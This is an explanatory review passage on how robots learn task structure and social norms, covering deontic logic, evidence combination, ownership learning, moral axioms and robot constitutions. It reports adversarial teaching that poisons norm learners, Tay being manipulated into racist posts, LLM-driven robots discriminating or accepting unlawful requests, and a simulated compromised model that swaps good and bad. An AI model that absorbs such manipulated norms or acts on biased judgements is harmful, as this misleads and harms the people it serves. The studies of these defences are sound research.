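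The idea behind the merging is that two histories belong to the same stage if exactly the same sequences of actions can follow both. "Cup to sink, paper to bin" and "paper to bin, cup to sink" would end in the same stage, because only wiping the table remains in both cases.

The resulting policy had 39% fewer parameters and raised success from 90.6% to 96.8% on the fixed sequence and from 15.9% to 28.2% on the drawer task. ENAP can also learn directly from demonstrations. On a physical robot, that version completed 88% to 94% of attempts at stacking Lego, sorting objects and hanging up a clothes hanger, compared with 59% to 76% for π0.5. When a Lego brick did not fit, the state machine kept the robot in the alignment stage, so the robot tried again.

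Nobody had labelled the stages, so FLOWER's internal activity must contain enough information to tell them apart. However, FLOWER may not have used that information in the same way as ENAP. ENAP performed better than FLOWER, so ENAP's state machine can't be a complete description of what FLOWER was doing.

A network can also learn to write plans without a planning program. In *Learning Task and Motion Plans from Real Demonstrations with Hybrid Flow Matching*, Redondo Garcia, Matoses Gimenez and Alonso-Mora (2026) trained one network to produce a plan and a movement together. The movement starts as random noise, as in π0.7, and the plan starts with every word hidden. The network refines both over the same 100 rounds, so each can influence the other.

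The researchers recorded 109 demonstrations of a wheeled robot stacking three cubes. The steps left after each action could serve as another demonstration, so each recording gave them several training examples. This also let the robot make a new plan after every action. In scenes it had not seen, 76% of its plans were valid. Nearly all were valid when four or fewer actions remained, but only a third were when 13 or more remained. The researchers used preconditions and effects only to grade the plans, but they did supply the vocabulary, a grammar for combining the words, and labels for the recorded actions.

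Writing a plan made almost no difference to whether the robot finished the task. In simulation, the network that wrote plans completed 53% of the tasks, and a version that produced only movements completed 52%. Most failures came from grasps or placements that were a few centimetres off. Making a new plan after every action helped more, raising completion from 40% to 53%. The physical robot built the tower in about 30% of runs that needed a short plan and 10% of those that needed a long one.

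Physical Intelligence's policies have worked for longer on physical robots, but the robot that made espresso for 13 hours was repeating one practised task that took a few minutes. Even these policies, which are strong examples of copying, use subtask phrases that work something like the steps of a plan.

### Having a plan, writing it down and letting people change it

A policy may have learned the structure of a task without expressing it in symbols, and the people who live with the robot may not be able to read symbols if it does use them. Researchers often use experiments on one of these questions (whether the policy has learned the structure, whether it uses symbols, and whether people can read them) to argue about another.

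How a learner handles situations it has never met indicates whether it has learned the task's structure. Researchers could run the four-block puzzle in a simulation where every grasp works and score only the moves the policy attempts. If a VLA trained on three blocks chose the right moves for four and five, it would have learned more than a sequence. They could also change the internal activity that seems to represent a completed step and see whether the robot repeats the step. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) cites recent work on observing and controlling such features in VLAs.

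To test whether the structure has to be symbolic, researchers would have to give symbolic and non-symbolic systems the same knowledge. They could keep Duggan and colleagues' movement networks and replace the operators with a neural network that predicts the result of each move, trained on the same labelled recordings. Both versions would search ahead for a solution. If the symbolic version still did better on larger puzzles, the symbols would explain the advantage. If the two did equally well, the advantage would come from searching ahead or from the movement networks. The near tie on the cube tower (53% versus 52%) suggests that symbols add little when the main problem is grasping, while the ALFWorld results suggest that exact preconditions matter when the robot has to search through many possible actions.

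None of these studies tested whether people can read and change the structure. Showing the family a plan on a screen gives them no control if the policy doesn't follow it, and OpenVLA-OFT failed to follow many of its commands. ENAP's stages are only numbered clusters until a language model gives them names such as "Hold", and those names might be wrong. An experiment could plant the same mistake in four robots and have untrained people try to find and fix it: one robot with operators, one with a state machine, one with a list of steps, and one with a VLA that accepts spoken corrections. If the mistake were a missing condition about ownership, a successful correction would make the robot ask about the lodger's next envelope and still throw away the rest of the paper.

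## How a robot can store and learn a norm

Once someone notices that the robot needs a condition about ownership, the robot has to store that condition in a form that also applies when it tidies a desk or empties a car. Ideally, the robot would also learn the next such condition without anyone first noticing that it was missing.

### What makes something a norm

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a certain context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do too. Joining the queue to order coffee is a norm because customers expect it of one another. Many people also put milk in their coffee, but this is only a widespread preference, since nobody demands it of anyone else.

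Other people's demands also distinguish norms from goals. A parent who wants the table clear by eight can give up this goal without wronging anybody. Task rules are closer to norms, because the family will correct a robot that puts a cup in the wrong place, but the robot has only done its job badly. If it throws away the lodger's envelope, the lodger has grounds to blame someone, and the family may offer the excuse that the envelope looked like rubbish. Malle and colleagues leave punishment and criticism out of their definition of a norm, because a community could have a norm that nobody has ever had to enforce.

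In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2021) think a robot should record what people do separately from what they demand. Cheating is common, for example, but most people condemn it, so a robot that inferred what is allowed from what is common would wrongly conclude that cheating is allowed.

A robot can also be mistaken about whether a norm exists. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* notes that a person may follow a norm that others neither obey nor expect anyone to obey. The chapter adds that "enough people" usually means a majority, though this can vary with the norm and the community.

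### Four properties of human norms

In the same chapter, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) propose that human norms have four properties. Each places a demand on a robot's memory:

- People learn norms flexibly but store them in a general logical format. A robot therefore needs a format that can hold what it learns from a sign, a spoken instruction, someone's behaviour or a disapproving look.
- Norms have a structure. Malle and colleagues later suggested a network with widely shared norms at its centre and weaker ones at its edge, so the memory needs links between norms as well as a list of them.
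- The context activates the relevant norms. The memory must let the robot find the norms for a library quickly, without checking every norm it knows.
- People update their norms continuously. The robot has to store how strong its evidence is, so that a new observation can change a norm without erasing everything that came before.

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, report how much norms depend on context. People looked at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library and a boardroom, and typed what one is supposed to do there. Of the seven most common answers for each scene, 95% appeared only for that scene. For actions that people considered allowed, the figure was 84%.

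A robot could activate norms in two ways. It could first recognize its setting, such as a library, and then retrieve all the norms for that setting. Or single features could activate norms directly, so that seeing somebody else's phone retrieves the norms about other people's phones in any setting. The second method seems better for the lodger's envelope, because handwriting on a piece of paper is a reason for caution in any room.

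### Obligatory, permitted or forbidden

Sarathy and colleagues write a norm as

N = D_C A,

where C is the context, A is an action or state, and D is one of three operators: obligatory (O), permitted (P) or forbidden (F). Logicians call these deontic operators. "In the library, yelling is forbidden" becomes F_library yelling.

The robot is rarely certain of a norm, so the operator also has an interval [α, β] between 0 and 1. The interval comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence that can leave some belief unassigned. Suppose the evidence gives 0.2 to "permitted" and 0.3 to "not permitted", and leaves 0.5 unassigned. Then α is 0.2, the belief that directly supports "permitted", and β is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, all the belief that doesn't count against it.

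A single probability of 0.5 could mean that the robot has no evidence or that it has a lot of evidence that is evenly divided. The interval distinguishes these cases because it is [0, 1] in the first and close to [0.5, 0.5] in the second. With no evidence, the robot should ask someone, but when the evidence is divided, finding out why people disagree would help more than another opinion.

Sarathy and colleagues update the interval with a weighted average. If each witness gives a clear answer, e, which is 1 for "permitted" and 0 for "not permitted", the update amounts to

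α_new = (1 − p)α + pe and β_new = (1 − p)β + pe,

where p is the weight of a new witness. Suppose the family's robot wants to know whether it may throw away paper with handwriting on it, and p is 0.2:

| Witness | Answer | Interval for "permitted" |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | [0, 1] |
| Parent | No | [0, 0.8] |
| Lodger | No | [0, 0.64] |
| Child | Yes | [0.2, 0.71] |

Each witness makes the interval 20% narrower, whatever they answer, so its width reflects only the amount of evidence, while disagreement shows in its position. The latest witness counts most. If the child had spoken first, the final interval would have been [0.13, 0.64]. Giving later witnesses more weight is useful when norms are changing, but otherwise it lets the order in which witnesses happen to speak affect the result.

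The researchers tested the method on survey answers, which they treated as observations by a simulated robot moving from a library into a boardroom. In the survey, 42% of people thought talking was permitted in the library, and everyone thought it was permitted in the boardroom. The robot ended with the interval [0.27, 0.64] for the library and [0.62, 1.0] for the boardroom.

A second simulated robot could not tell which room it was in when it was near the doorway, so it counted some observations towards both rooms. Its interval for talking in the library, [0.57, 0.78], was narrower than the first robot's but excluded the true value of 0.42. A robot can therefore become more confident in a norm by counting evidence from another context.

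### What behaviour reveals

A survey asks people directly what is permitted, but a robot in a home mostly sees what they do. At the beach on a hot day, a robot would see many people eating ice cream and many people queueing for it, but only the queueing follows a norm. Malle and colleagues describe several clues to the difference. People queue in much the same way but eat their ice cream in different ways. Queueing takes up each person's time but benefits others, and anyone who pushes in may provoke a protest.

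The cost of an action is especially useful evidence. Suppose a parent finds an envelope with writing on it. Dropping it in the bin costs 1 point of effort, and going upstairs to ask the lodger costs 4. Under the exponential formula for inferring goals, a parent with no reason to ask would go upstairs with probability

e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.05.

A trip upstairs suggests that the parent had some reason to ask. The reason could be personal kindness, but if several people make the same trip, a shared norm is a better explanation.

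Prohibitions are harder to observe than prescriptions, because people who obey them usually do nothing visible. When the family members don't throw away one another's letters, for example, the robot sees no action it could learn from. It would have to see someone break the norm or break it itself, which Malle and colleagues call a costly way to learn. Praise does not help much either, since people rarely praise ordinary good behaviour. Malle and colleagues recommend giving the robot some norms at the start and letting it learn others from instruction, observation and feedback.

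### A robot that learns who owns what

The robot that Tan and colleagues built can learn a prohibition when somebody stops it. It stores general rules, permissions for single objects, and the probability that each person owns each object. Two people can own something together, so the probabilities for one object may add up to more than 1. A rule that protects property looks like this:

forbid trash if ownedBy any

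The robot applies such a rule according to how sure it is about the owner. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, and she is the only person it knows, the prohibition has a strength of 0.75. The robot obeys the prohibition if its strength is above a threshold the user has set.

Suppose the family's robot receives these corrections while clearing the table:

| Object | Colour | Owner | May the robot throw it away? |
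|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | White | Lodger | No |
| Letter | Blue | Parent | No |
| Napkin | White | Nobody | Yes |

To generalise from "don't throw that away", the robot starts with the broadest rule, which forbids throwing anything away. It then searches for conditions that still protect the forbidden object but cover as few permitted ones as possible. The condition "if it is white" would protect the envelope but also the napkin, while "if somebody owns it" protects the envelope and the letter but not the napkin. When a later permission contradicts a rule, the robot adds an exception to the rule instead of starting again.

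People can also state a rule directly. The robot assumes they may have left out a condition, so it can narrow the rule but doesn't broaden it. Somebody who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "while I'm using it", but almost never means "Don't touch anyone's stuff!"

To guess who owns an object, the robot uses its position, its colour, and when each person last handled it. A reprimand provides further evidence through Bayes' rule:

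P(lodger owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | lodger owns it) × P(lodger owns it) / P(forbidden).

Suppose the robot gives the lodger a 0.3 chance of owning the envelope and the parent a 0.2 chance, and treats these as independent. If its only rule is the property rule, the probability that throwing the envelope away is forbidden is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. When somebody says "Don't throw that away", the probability that the lodger owns it rises to 0.3 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68, and the parent's rises to 0.2 / 0.44 ≈ 0.45. If the envelope were red and another rule protected all red objects, the robot would already have expected the reprimand, so it would learn nothing about the owner.

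An unexpected reprimand might mean that the object has an owner or that the robot is missing a rule. Tan and colleagues chose a simple threshold for deciding which. The robot looks for new rules if more than 10% of the permissions people have given contradict its current ones. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and changes its beliefs about ownership.

They tested the system with 20 simulated blocks and three owners. The robot had to learn three rules: throw away nothing that anyone owns, pick up nothing that a certain person owns, and collect nothing red. The table shows how often the rules it learned predicted correctly whether an action was allowed:

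| Objects with known permissions | Ownership certain | Ownership 40–80% certain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time. With little or uncertain information, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the true ones, even when many of their predictions were right. The family would have the same problem as with the robot that sorted cups by which side of the table they were on, but here they could read the rules and correct them.

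In another test, the simulated robot had to throw away everything it was allowed to, learning the rules from corrections as it went. It made 6.3 mistakes on average over the 20 objects, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. The robot learned quickly, but six mistakes in a real house could mean several lost possessions.

Tan and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a physical two-armed robot called Baxter. When Baxter tried to throw away a red object, a person said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter then left the other red objects alone because it correctly predicted that they belonged to the same person. Later it refused a second person's request to throw away one of these objects, but complied when he said it was his. This raises the question of whose claims of ownership the robot should accept.

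This system comes closest to what the lodger needs, because it can represent the difference between the envelope and rubbish. But its designers built in the idea of ownership, and its rules can only forbid or allow an action. The family's norm depends on the order of events, because the robot must ask before throwing the envelope away. Tan and colleagues leave norms that involve time, such as those for borrowing, to future work.

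### Norms that depend on what happened earlier

Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about sequences of events. It adds four operators to ordinary logic: G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the norm about the envelope becomes

(¬throw U permission) ∨ G ¬throw.

The robot satisfies the first half if permission eventually comes and it does not throw the envelope away before then. It satisfies the second half if it never throws the envelope away.

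A reward that depends only on the present situation cannot express this norm. Once the envelope is in the bin, the kitchen may look the same whether or not the robot asked first. An engineer could add "has received permission" to the description of the situation, but would have to foresee the need. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (2018) similarly argues that learned reward functions may be unable to represent norms with complex timing and are hard to interpret.

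Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced the problem of learning such formulas from behaviour in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017). They wanted to combine the readability of formulas with inverse reinforcement learning's ability to generalise. The learner observes sequences of actions and looks for a formula that explains them.

A useful formula has to hold in the demonstrations and also rule out much of what the person could have done instead. "The robot throws the envelope away or it doesn't" is true every evening, so it is as uninformative as a reward function that gives zero points for everything. The formula also has to be reasonably short, because a list of everything that happened on three evenings would fit those evenings perfectly but apply to no others.

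*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) compares this approach with inverse reinforcement learning on demonstrators that follow explicit temporal norms and on demonstrators that maximise a reward. A comparison needs both because each method has an advantage when the demonstrator matches its assumptions.

### When norms conflict

Sometimes a robot cannot obey all of its norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, have it choose the behaviour with the lowest expected violation cost. To find how badly a sequence of events violates a norm, they count the fewest time steps that one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy it. Later steps count for less. Each norm i has a weight wᵢ, and the total cost is

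w₁ × violation of norm 1 + w₂ × violation of norm 2 + …

Suppose the family has a norm that the table must always be clear after dinner, with a weight of 1, and the property norm about asking before throwing away the envelope has a weight of 12. The lodger is out. If the robot throws the envelope away immediately, it violates the property norm at one step, for a penalty of 12. If it leaves the envelope on the table for five steps, it violates the tidiness norm five times, for a total penalty of 5, ignoring the discount for later steps. The robot should therefore wait.

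Without the discount, however, waiting 13 steps would cost 13, and throwing the envelope away would become the better choice. Many small violations would then outweigh a serious one, which is the same weakness that makes a weighted sum of rewards a poor way to store prohibitions. The discount prevents this here because, if each step counts 90% as much as the one before, even waiting forever costs only 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. But with a weight of 8 for the property norm, the robot would still throw the envelope away if it expected a long wait. A robot with more options might put the envelope on a shelf and violate neither norm.

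*Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018) proposes that the weights can also come from observation. Suppose a parent leaves the envelope on the table for five steps when they could have thrown it away. If the parent behaves according to this model, the property norm must weigh at least about five times as much as the tidiness norm. The robot would need to see harder choices to learn whether it weighs more than that. Kasenberg and Scheutz used a simulation of vacuum cleaning to test their method for resolving conflicts, which shows that the calculation can work but not that it gives the weights people would want.

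### Teaching norms in sentences

A person could save the robot much of this inference by stating the norm. Olson and Forbus built a system that learns norms from sentences such as "You should not eat in the bathroom." It stores each one as a frame with four slots:

- the behaviour, here eating;
- the context, here the bathroom;
- the evaluation, which is obligatory, optional or impermissible;
- the prevalence, which ranges from "continuously" to "never".

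A sentence's wording determines which slot the system fills. "Should" and "must" mark an action as obligatory, "can" and "may" mark it as optional, and "should not" marks it as impermissible. "People often cry at funerals" gives a prevalence but no evaluation. The system can therefore learn both that people sometimes steal and that they should not.

The system treats each sentence as evidence and assigns 0.9 of its belief to what the sentence states, leaving 0.1 undecided because no speaker is completely reliable. It combines evidence from different sentences using Dempster's rule, which multiplies the belief values, discards combinations that contradict each other, and scales up the rest to add up to 1.

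In one example, five sources give advice about eating on the bus. A driver and a sign present it as optional, two friends say not to do it, and a stranger says that one should. To find the belief in "optional", the system considers the combinations in which at least one of the two sources for it counts and the other three remain undecided. These have a total weight of

(1 − 0.1²) × 0.1³ = 0.00099.

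The weight for "impermissible" is the same, because it also has two sources. "Obligatory" has only one, so its weight is 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00009. The weight for "undecided" is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. The four weights add up to 0.00208. Dividing each by this total gives roughly 0.48 each for "optional" and "impermissible", 0.04 for "obligatory" and 0.005 for "undecided".

The order of the speakers makes no difference, unlike in Sarathy and colleagues' method. But the rule has discarded 99.8% of the original weight as contradictory. Almost no belief remains undecided after five sentences, so the intervals for "optional" and "impermissible" are very narrow and just below 0.5. They correctly show that people disagree, but they probably overstate how much the system has learned from five people.

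Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that expressed norms and 135 that did not, such as "Karli yelled in the library." It found a norm in all 100 but also wrongly found one in a quarter of the others. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The questions covered norms it had just been taught, and each sentence had only one action and at most one place. The test therefore shows that the system can record norms reliably, but doesn't show whether it can apply them to a new situation.

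### Collecting a community's norms before the robot arrives

The family can state only the norms that they think of. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, describe a method developed at Brown University for collecting norms from a whole community and testing the robot before it starts work:

1. Researchers define the robot's role and ask members of the community which norms apply to it in various contexts.
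2. They store the answers in a "starting norm base", which lists the action, context and strength of each norm.
3. The robot proposes actions in a text-based game or in virtual reality, and people from the community correct it.
4. The researchers add these corrections and test again, and the robot begins work only when it follows the norms reliably.

To try out the first step, the researchers showed 80 people pictures of eight everyday scenes and gave them up to a minute per scene to type what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. People listed on average about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, and agreed less about the prohibitions. Of the ten most common prescriptions for each scene, 87.5% applied to only one scene, compared with 46% of the prohibitions.

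In a second experiment, 100 people judged whether given norms applied to a scene. Almost all of them recognised the prescriptions that others had listed for it, and they recognised prescriptions faster than prohibitions. The researchers conclude that a robot must know what it is supposed to do in each context, because people will think of these norms first.

The results also suggest that a survey could miss the norm about the envelope. People asked what is not allowed at a dinner table would probably mention talking with one's mouth full before throwing away a lodger's phone number. In the game, the robot could learn this norm without anyone losing an envelope, because someone is likely to object if it proposes to throw away all the paper on the table.

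The game can reveal several kinds of mistake. A robot that assists nurses, for example, may confuse an empty corridor with a patient's room, and the teacher would then correct the context. If the robot lacks the norm that it needs a doctor's permission to collect pain medication, the teacher would add it. If the robot gives entering a room quickly priority over announcing itself, the teacher would change a norm's strength.

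Malle and colleagues represent a norm's strength on a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription. In four studies, Malle found that people consistently rank expressions by strength, with "frowned upon" weaker than "unacceptable", which is weaker than "forbidden" (*Graded Representations of Norm Strength*). A teacher could therefore use ordinary words to correct the strength a robot has stored for a norm.

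The robot's own efficiency goes on the same scale, for example as a mild prescription of 0.3, so the robot can weigh saving time against being polite. It is penalized for violating norms but not rewarded for obeying them, because otherwise it could collect endless points for all the norms it is not breaking. The researchers had run the surveys in 2020 but had not yet tested the full method with a robot.

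### Norms in language models

A robot with a language model starts with some knowledge of norms, because the model's training text contains many statements about how people should behave. FLEX relies on this knowledge when it extends a warning about a laptop to other electronics. However, a household may have its own norms that no general text records.

In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) argues that artificial agents still fundamentally lack social and moral competence. One example is a voice assistant that announces the weather while its owner is asleep. A large language model would probably answer correctly if asked whether this was acceptable. But nobody asks in the bedroom, so the assistant has to recognise for itself that the norm applies.

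Recognising a context has become easier since 2019, when Malle and colleagues thought that artificial agents could not yet identify the relations between people, roles and places that define it. Vision-language models can now describe many of these relations from a picture, though they make mistakes. A robot might still describe the scene correctly, state the right norm, and break it, because the words passed to the network that controls its arm may not change how the arm moves.

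The family also cannot look up or edit a single norm in a language model, just as they could not edit one step of a skill stored in a neural network. One remedy would be to have the model write down its norms in the form that Olson and Forbus or Sarathy and colleagues use, and to treat it as one source of evidence among several. With a weight of 0.2, its answer that the robot must not throw away handwritten paper would change the interval for "permitted" from [0, 1] to [0, 0.8], and the family could easily outweigh it. But the robot would have to count the model only once, because ten identical answers would shrink the interval to [0, 0.11] even though the last nine added no new evidence.

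## Can norms learned from people be trusted?

A robot can correctly tally what people tell and show it and still learn a bad norm, because those people may be wrong. A child might jokingly tell a household robot that the lodger's letters always go in the bin. The parents might have an unfair opinion of the lodger and act on it every day. Researchers disagree about how to protect robots from learning such norms.

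### Where the norms should come from

Rolf, Crook and Steil (2018) want robots to learn what the people around them accept. The University of Oxford's *From social interaction to ethical AI*, a talk abstract with the same title as their paper, gives two reasons. First, much of the debate about ethical machines concerns dilemmas on which people themselves disagree, so it gives the robot no standard to meet. Second, engineers can't vet a machine before use in the usual way if it keeps changing through contact with people. Such a robot has to work out which behaviour complies with social and moral norms, and respond when people approve or object.

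In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) object that a robot of this kind adopts common opinion whether or not that opinion is moral. They separate morality from convention. Whether people may slurp soup from the bowl depends on what their community agrees on, but hitting someone would be wrong even if the whole community approved. Their system learns conventions from people and tests everything it learns against fixed moral axioms. Olson describes such axioms as norms that humans collectively agree on, though someone has to decide which norms those are.

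Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind favour rules in ordinary language. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, they call a list of such rules a robot constitution. A vision-language model receives the constitution and a proposed action, and judges whether the action breaks any rule. One of their constitutions requires the robot to respect the privacy and property of others, which should cover the lodger's envelope. The researchers want people to review and edit the rules before a robot uses them, and they don't recommend one constitution for everybody, because laws and cultures differ.

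### How a robot learns the wrong norm

A robot that learns from behaviour can mistake what is common for what is allowed, as in the cheating example. If the parents throw away most of the leaflets that arrive for the lodger and he never notices, the robot may conclude that the family is allowed to throw away his post.

A robot also learns little about prohibitions from watching people obey them. Suppose that, if there were no norm against it, people would throw away the lodger's letters on one evening in ten. Ten evenings without an incident would then have a probability of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 if there were no norm, and about 1 if there were. A robot that began with even odds would end up 1 / 1.35 ≈ 74% sure of the norm. It would need 28 evenings to become 95% sure, counting only those with a letter on the table, and it would need to have considered the norm as a possibility in the first place.

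Children need much less evidence. Schmidt and colleagues (2016) had three-year-olds watch an adult do something once, with no word or gesture to suggest that this was the right way. The children still treated the action as a rule, and objected when someone else acted differently. A robot with the same tendency would learn quickly, but it would also invent norms. If a parent once put the post to the left of the fruit bowl, the robot might correct everyone who put it on the right.

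A norm can also be correct in one place and wrong in another. In the family's kitchen, anyone may finish the leftovers in the fridge. If the robot moves to a shared flat and offers one tenant's leftovers to another, it wrongly applies the family's custom there. But the robot still has to generalise, or it would need to learn the norm about the envelope again for every room.

A robot can learn a prejudice from people who don't mean to teach it anything. If it sees a parent count the spoons every time the cleaner leaves, it may learn to treat cleaners as thieves. A robot that uses a language model could also pick up prejudice from the model's training text. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, published in the International Journal of Social Robotics in 2025, tested several language models on decisions a robot might face, such as whom to trust, whom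 to rescue and who should do which job. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". When requests could be worded freely, the models also accepted some that were dangerous, violent or unlawful, such as an instruction to take away someone's mobility aid.

The researchers tested the models' answers, and newer models have since replaced those models, so the results don't indicate how often a robot would discriminate today. Discrimination is also easy to miss when people check one action at a time. A robot that carries bags for some guests and not for others breaks no obvious rule with any single guest, so somebody has to compare how it treats different people.

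Finally, people may teach badly on purpose. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay got it to post racist messages within a day of its release. Olson uses Tay as an example when he discusses robustness, which he defines as a model's ability to cope with erroneous input.

Combining testimony mathematically gives little protection against this. Suppose a parent says that throwing away the lodger's letters is impermissible, and two children say that it is optional. As in the example of eating on the bus, each statement assigns 0.9 of the belief and leaves 0.1 undecided. Dempster's rule gives these weights:

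- optional: (1 − 0.1²) × 0.1 = 0.099
- impermissible: 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009
- undecided: 0.1³ = 0.001

Dividing by their total, 0.109, gives an interval of about [0.908, 0.917] for "optional". Olson and Forbus's system adopts a norm when the midpoint of its interval reaches 0.9, so two pranksters are enough to make it adopt "optional" even when an honest parent contradicts them.

### Testing what people say against moral axioms

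In the 2023 version of the system, testimony produces only beliefs, while the axioms produce knowledge, which always overrides belief. One axiom is that harming an agent is impermissible. To judge whether it may kick a dog, the system goes through four steps:

1. It imagines a situation in which someone kicks a dog.
2. It adds what it can infer from its background knowledge, namely that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it.
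3. It finds that the situation is now a case of harming an agent.
4. It concludes that kicking a dog is impermissible, however many people have told it otherwise.

If F means "forbidden" and → means "implies", the rule behind this is

from x → y and F(y), infer F(x).

Olson and Forbus tested whether this protects the system from bad teaching. They collected 133 descriptions of wrongdoing from studies of moral development, in which researchers ask people whether an act would become acceptable if an authority allowed it. Some described moral wrongs, such as hitting a person, and others described breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers. Olson and Forbus then reversed every evaluation to create an "Inverted World", in which hitting people and eating with one's fingers are obligatory. They taught these norms to two versions of the system and asked both about the 109 distinct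 cases. A good learner should reject the inverted moral norms and adopt the inverted conventions.

| | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral norms judged correctly | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Conventions learned | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The axioms blocked bad teaching and barely interfered with learning conventions. The system rejected only one convention, talking back to a teacher, because it found a connection between talking back and harm.

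All six moral failures involved duties to do something. The system resisted all 27 lessons that contradicted a prohibition, but only one of the seven that contradicted the duty to help. Obligations pass along implications in the opposite direction:

from x → y and O(x), infer O(y).

Sharing food with someone is a way of helping them, so a duty to share would imply a duty to help. The reverse doesn't hold, since there are other ways to help. The system therefore can't reject the lesson that one should not help an injured person. Olson and Forbus suggest replacing the general duty with specific ones, such as donating once a year.

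The test favoured the axioms in some respects. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, the researchers chose the label that fitted their axioms. They also added missing concepts to the system's background knowledge by hand. The Inverted World reversed only evaluations, whereas a clever bad teacher would lie about facts. The axiom against harm does not protect the dog if the system believes that dogs feel nothing. Similarly, an axiom against keeping people from things they need would protect the lodger's envelope only if the robot knew that he needed what was written on it.

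People may also reject the axioms. Olson and Forbus cite a Brahman belief that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. They intend their theory to rule this out as a moral prohibition, though the system could still learn it as a convention. Someone who wants robots to follow the norms a community accepts could reply that the community's moral judgement should count for more than the designers'.

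Axioms can also contradict each other. A surgeon's duty to cure a patient may require cutting the patient, which the axiom against harm forbids. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions because they identify real dilemmas, but the system still needs a way to resolve them. Learned norms can also conflict, as people add exceptions or change their minds. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) presents a logic for resolving these conflicts, and *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), by the same researchers, addresses planning when norms change.

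### Writing a robot constitution

Writing rules one at a time would miss most of the unusual situations a robot meets. Sermanet and colleagues therefore generate rules from pictures. They start with a photograph of an ordinary home or office and have a vision-language model suggest something that would make the scene risky, such as a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator adds it to the photograph. The vision-language model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, and a rule that would prevent the bad ones.

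To combine thousands of rules into a constitution, a program adds a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and adding it creates no ethical conflict. A language model can also amend a rule by generating a situation in which the rule gives the wrong result, rewriting the rule to handle that situation, and repeating the process. Under Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, for example, a robot may not injure a human being, which would stop it from performing life-saving surgery. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

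The researchers tested constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Some questions come with the altered pictures, while others are based on reports of injuries treated in American hospitals or on dilemmas in science fiction. The score is the percentage of answers that match people's judgements.

They also simulated a compromised model by telling it to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

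| Constitution | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best constitution raised the average score by almost 26 points, but raised the score in the normal condition by only 4. Without amendment, the 32 generated rules made the model's normal answers worse than having no rules. The model without a constitution also answered a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable rather than whether it broke a rule. Since the researchers compared 339 constitutions, the highest score is probably partly due to luck. These results suggest a small benefit for a household whose model hasn't been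 tampered with.

In another test, the model checked seven dangerous driving commands that an attack on a different system had produced. It caught five without a constitution or extra prompting, and all seven with some of the constitutions. However, a check that rejected every command would also have caught all seven. A constitution also can't help if the robot has the facts wrong. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot that agrees to deliver what it thinks is a cake but is really a bomb.

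Google DeepMind has since extended the benchmark. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, tests common-sense knowledge of physical safety, such as whether a box is too heavy to lift or whether to hand hot coffee to a child. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic (July 2026), measures whether the model that directs a robot refuses unsafe actions, can predict whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores.

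Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its newest reasoning model for robots made significant gains on two other safety tests, following physical constraints and detecting people nearby. These are the company's own results, and they concern injuries more than norms, so a robot that stops for every person who comes near it could still throw away the lodger's phone number.

### Whether people can inspect a robot's norms

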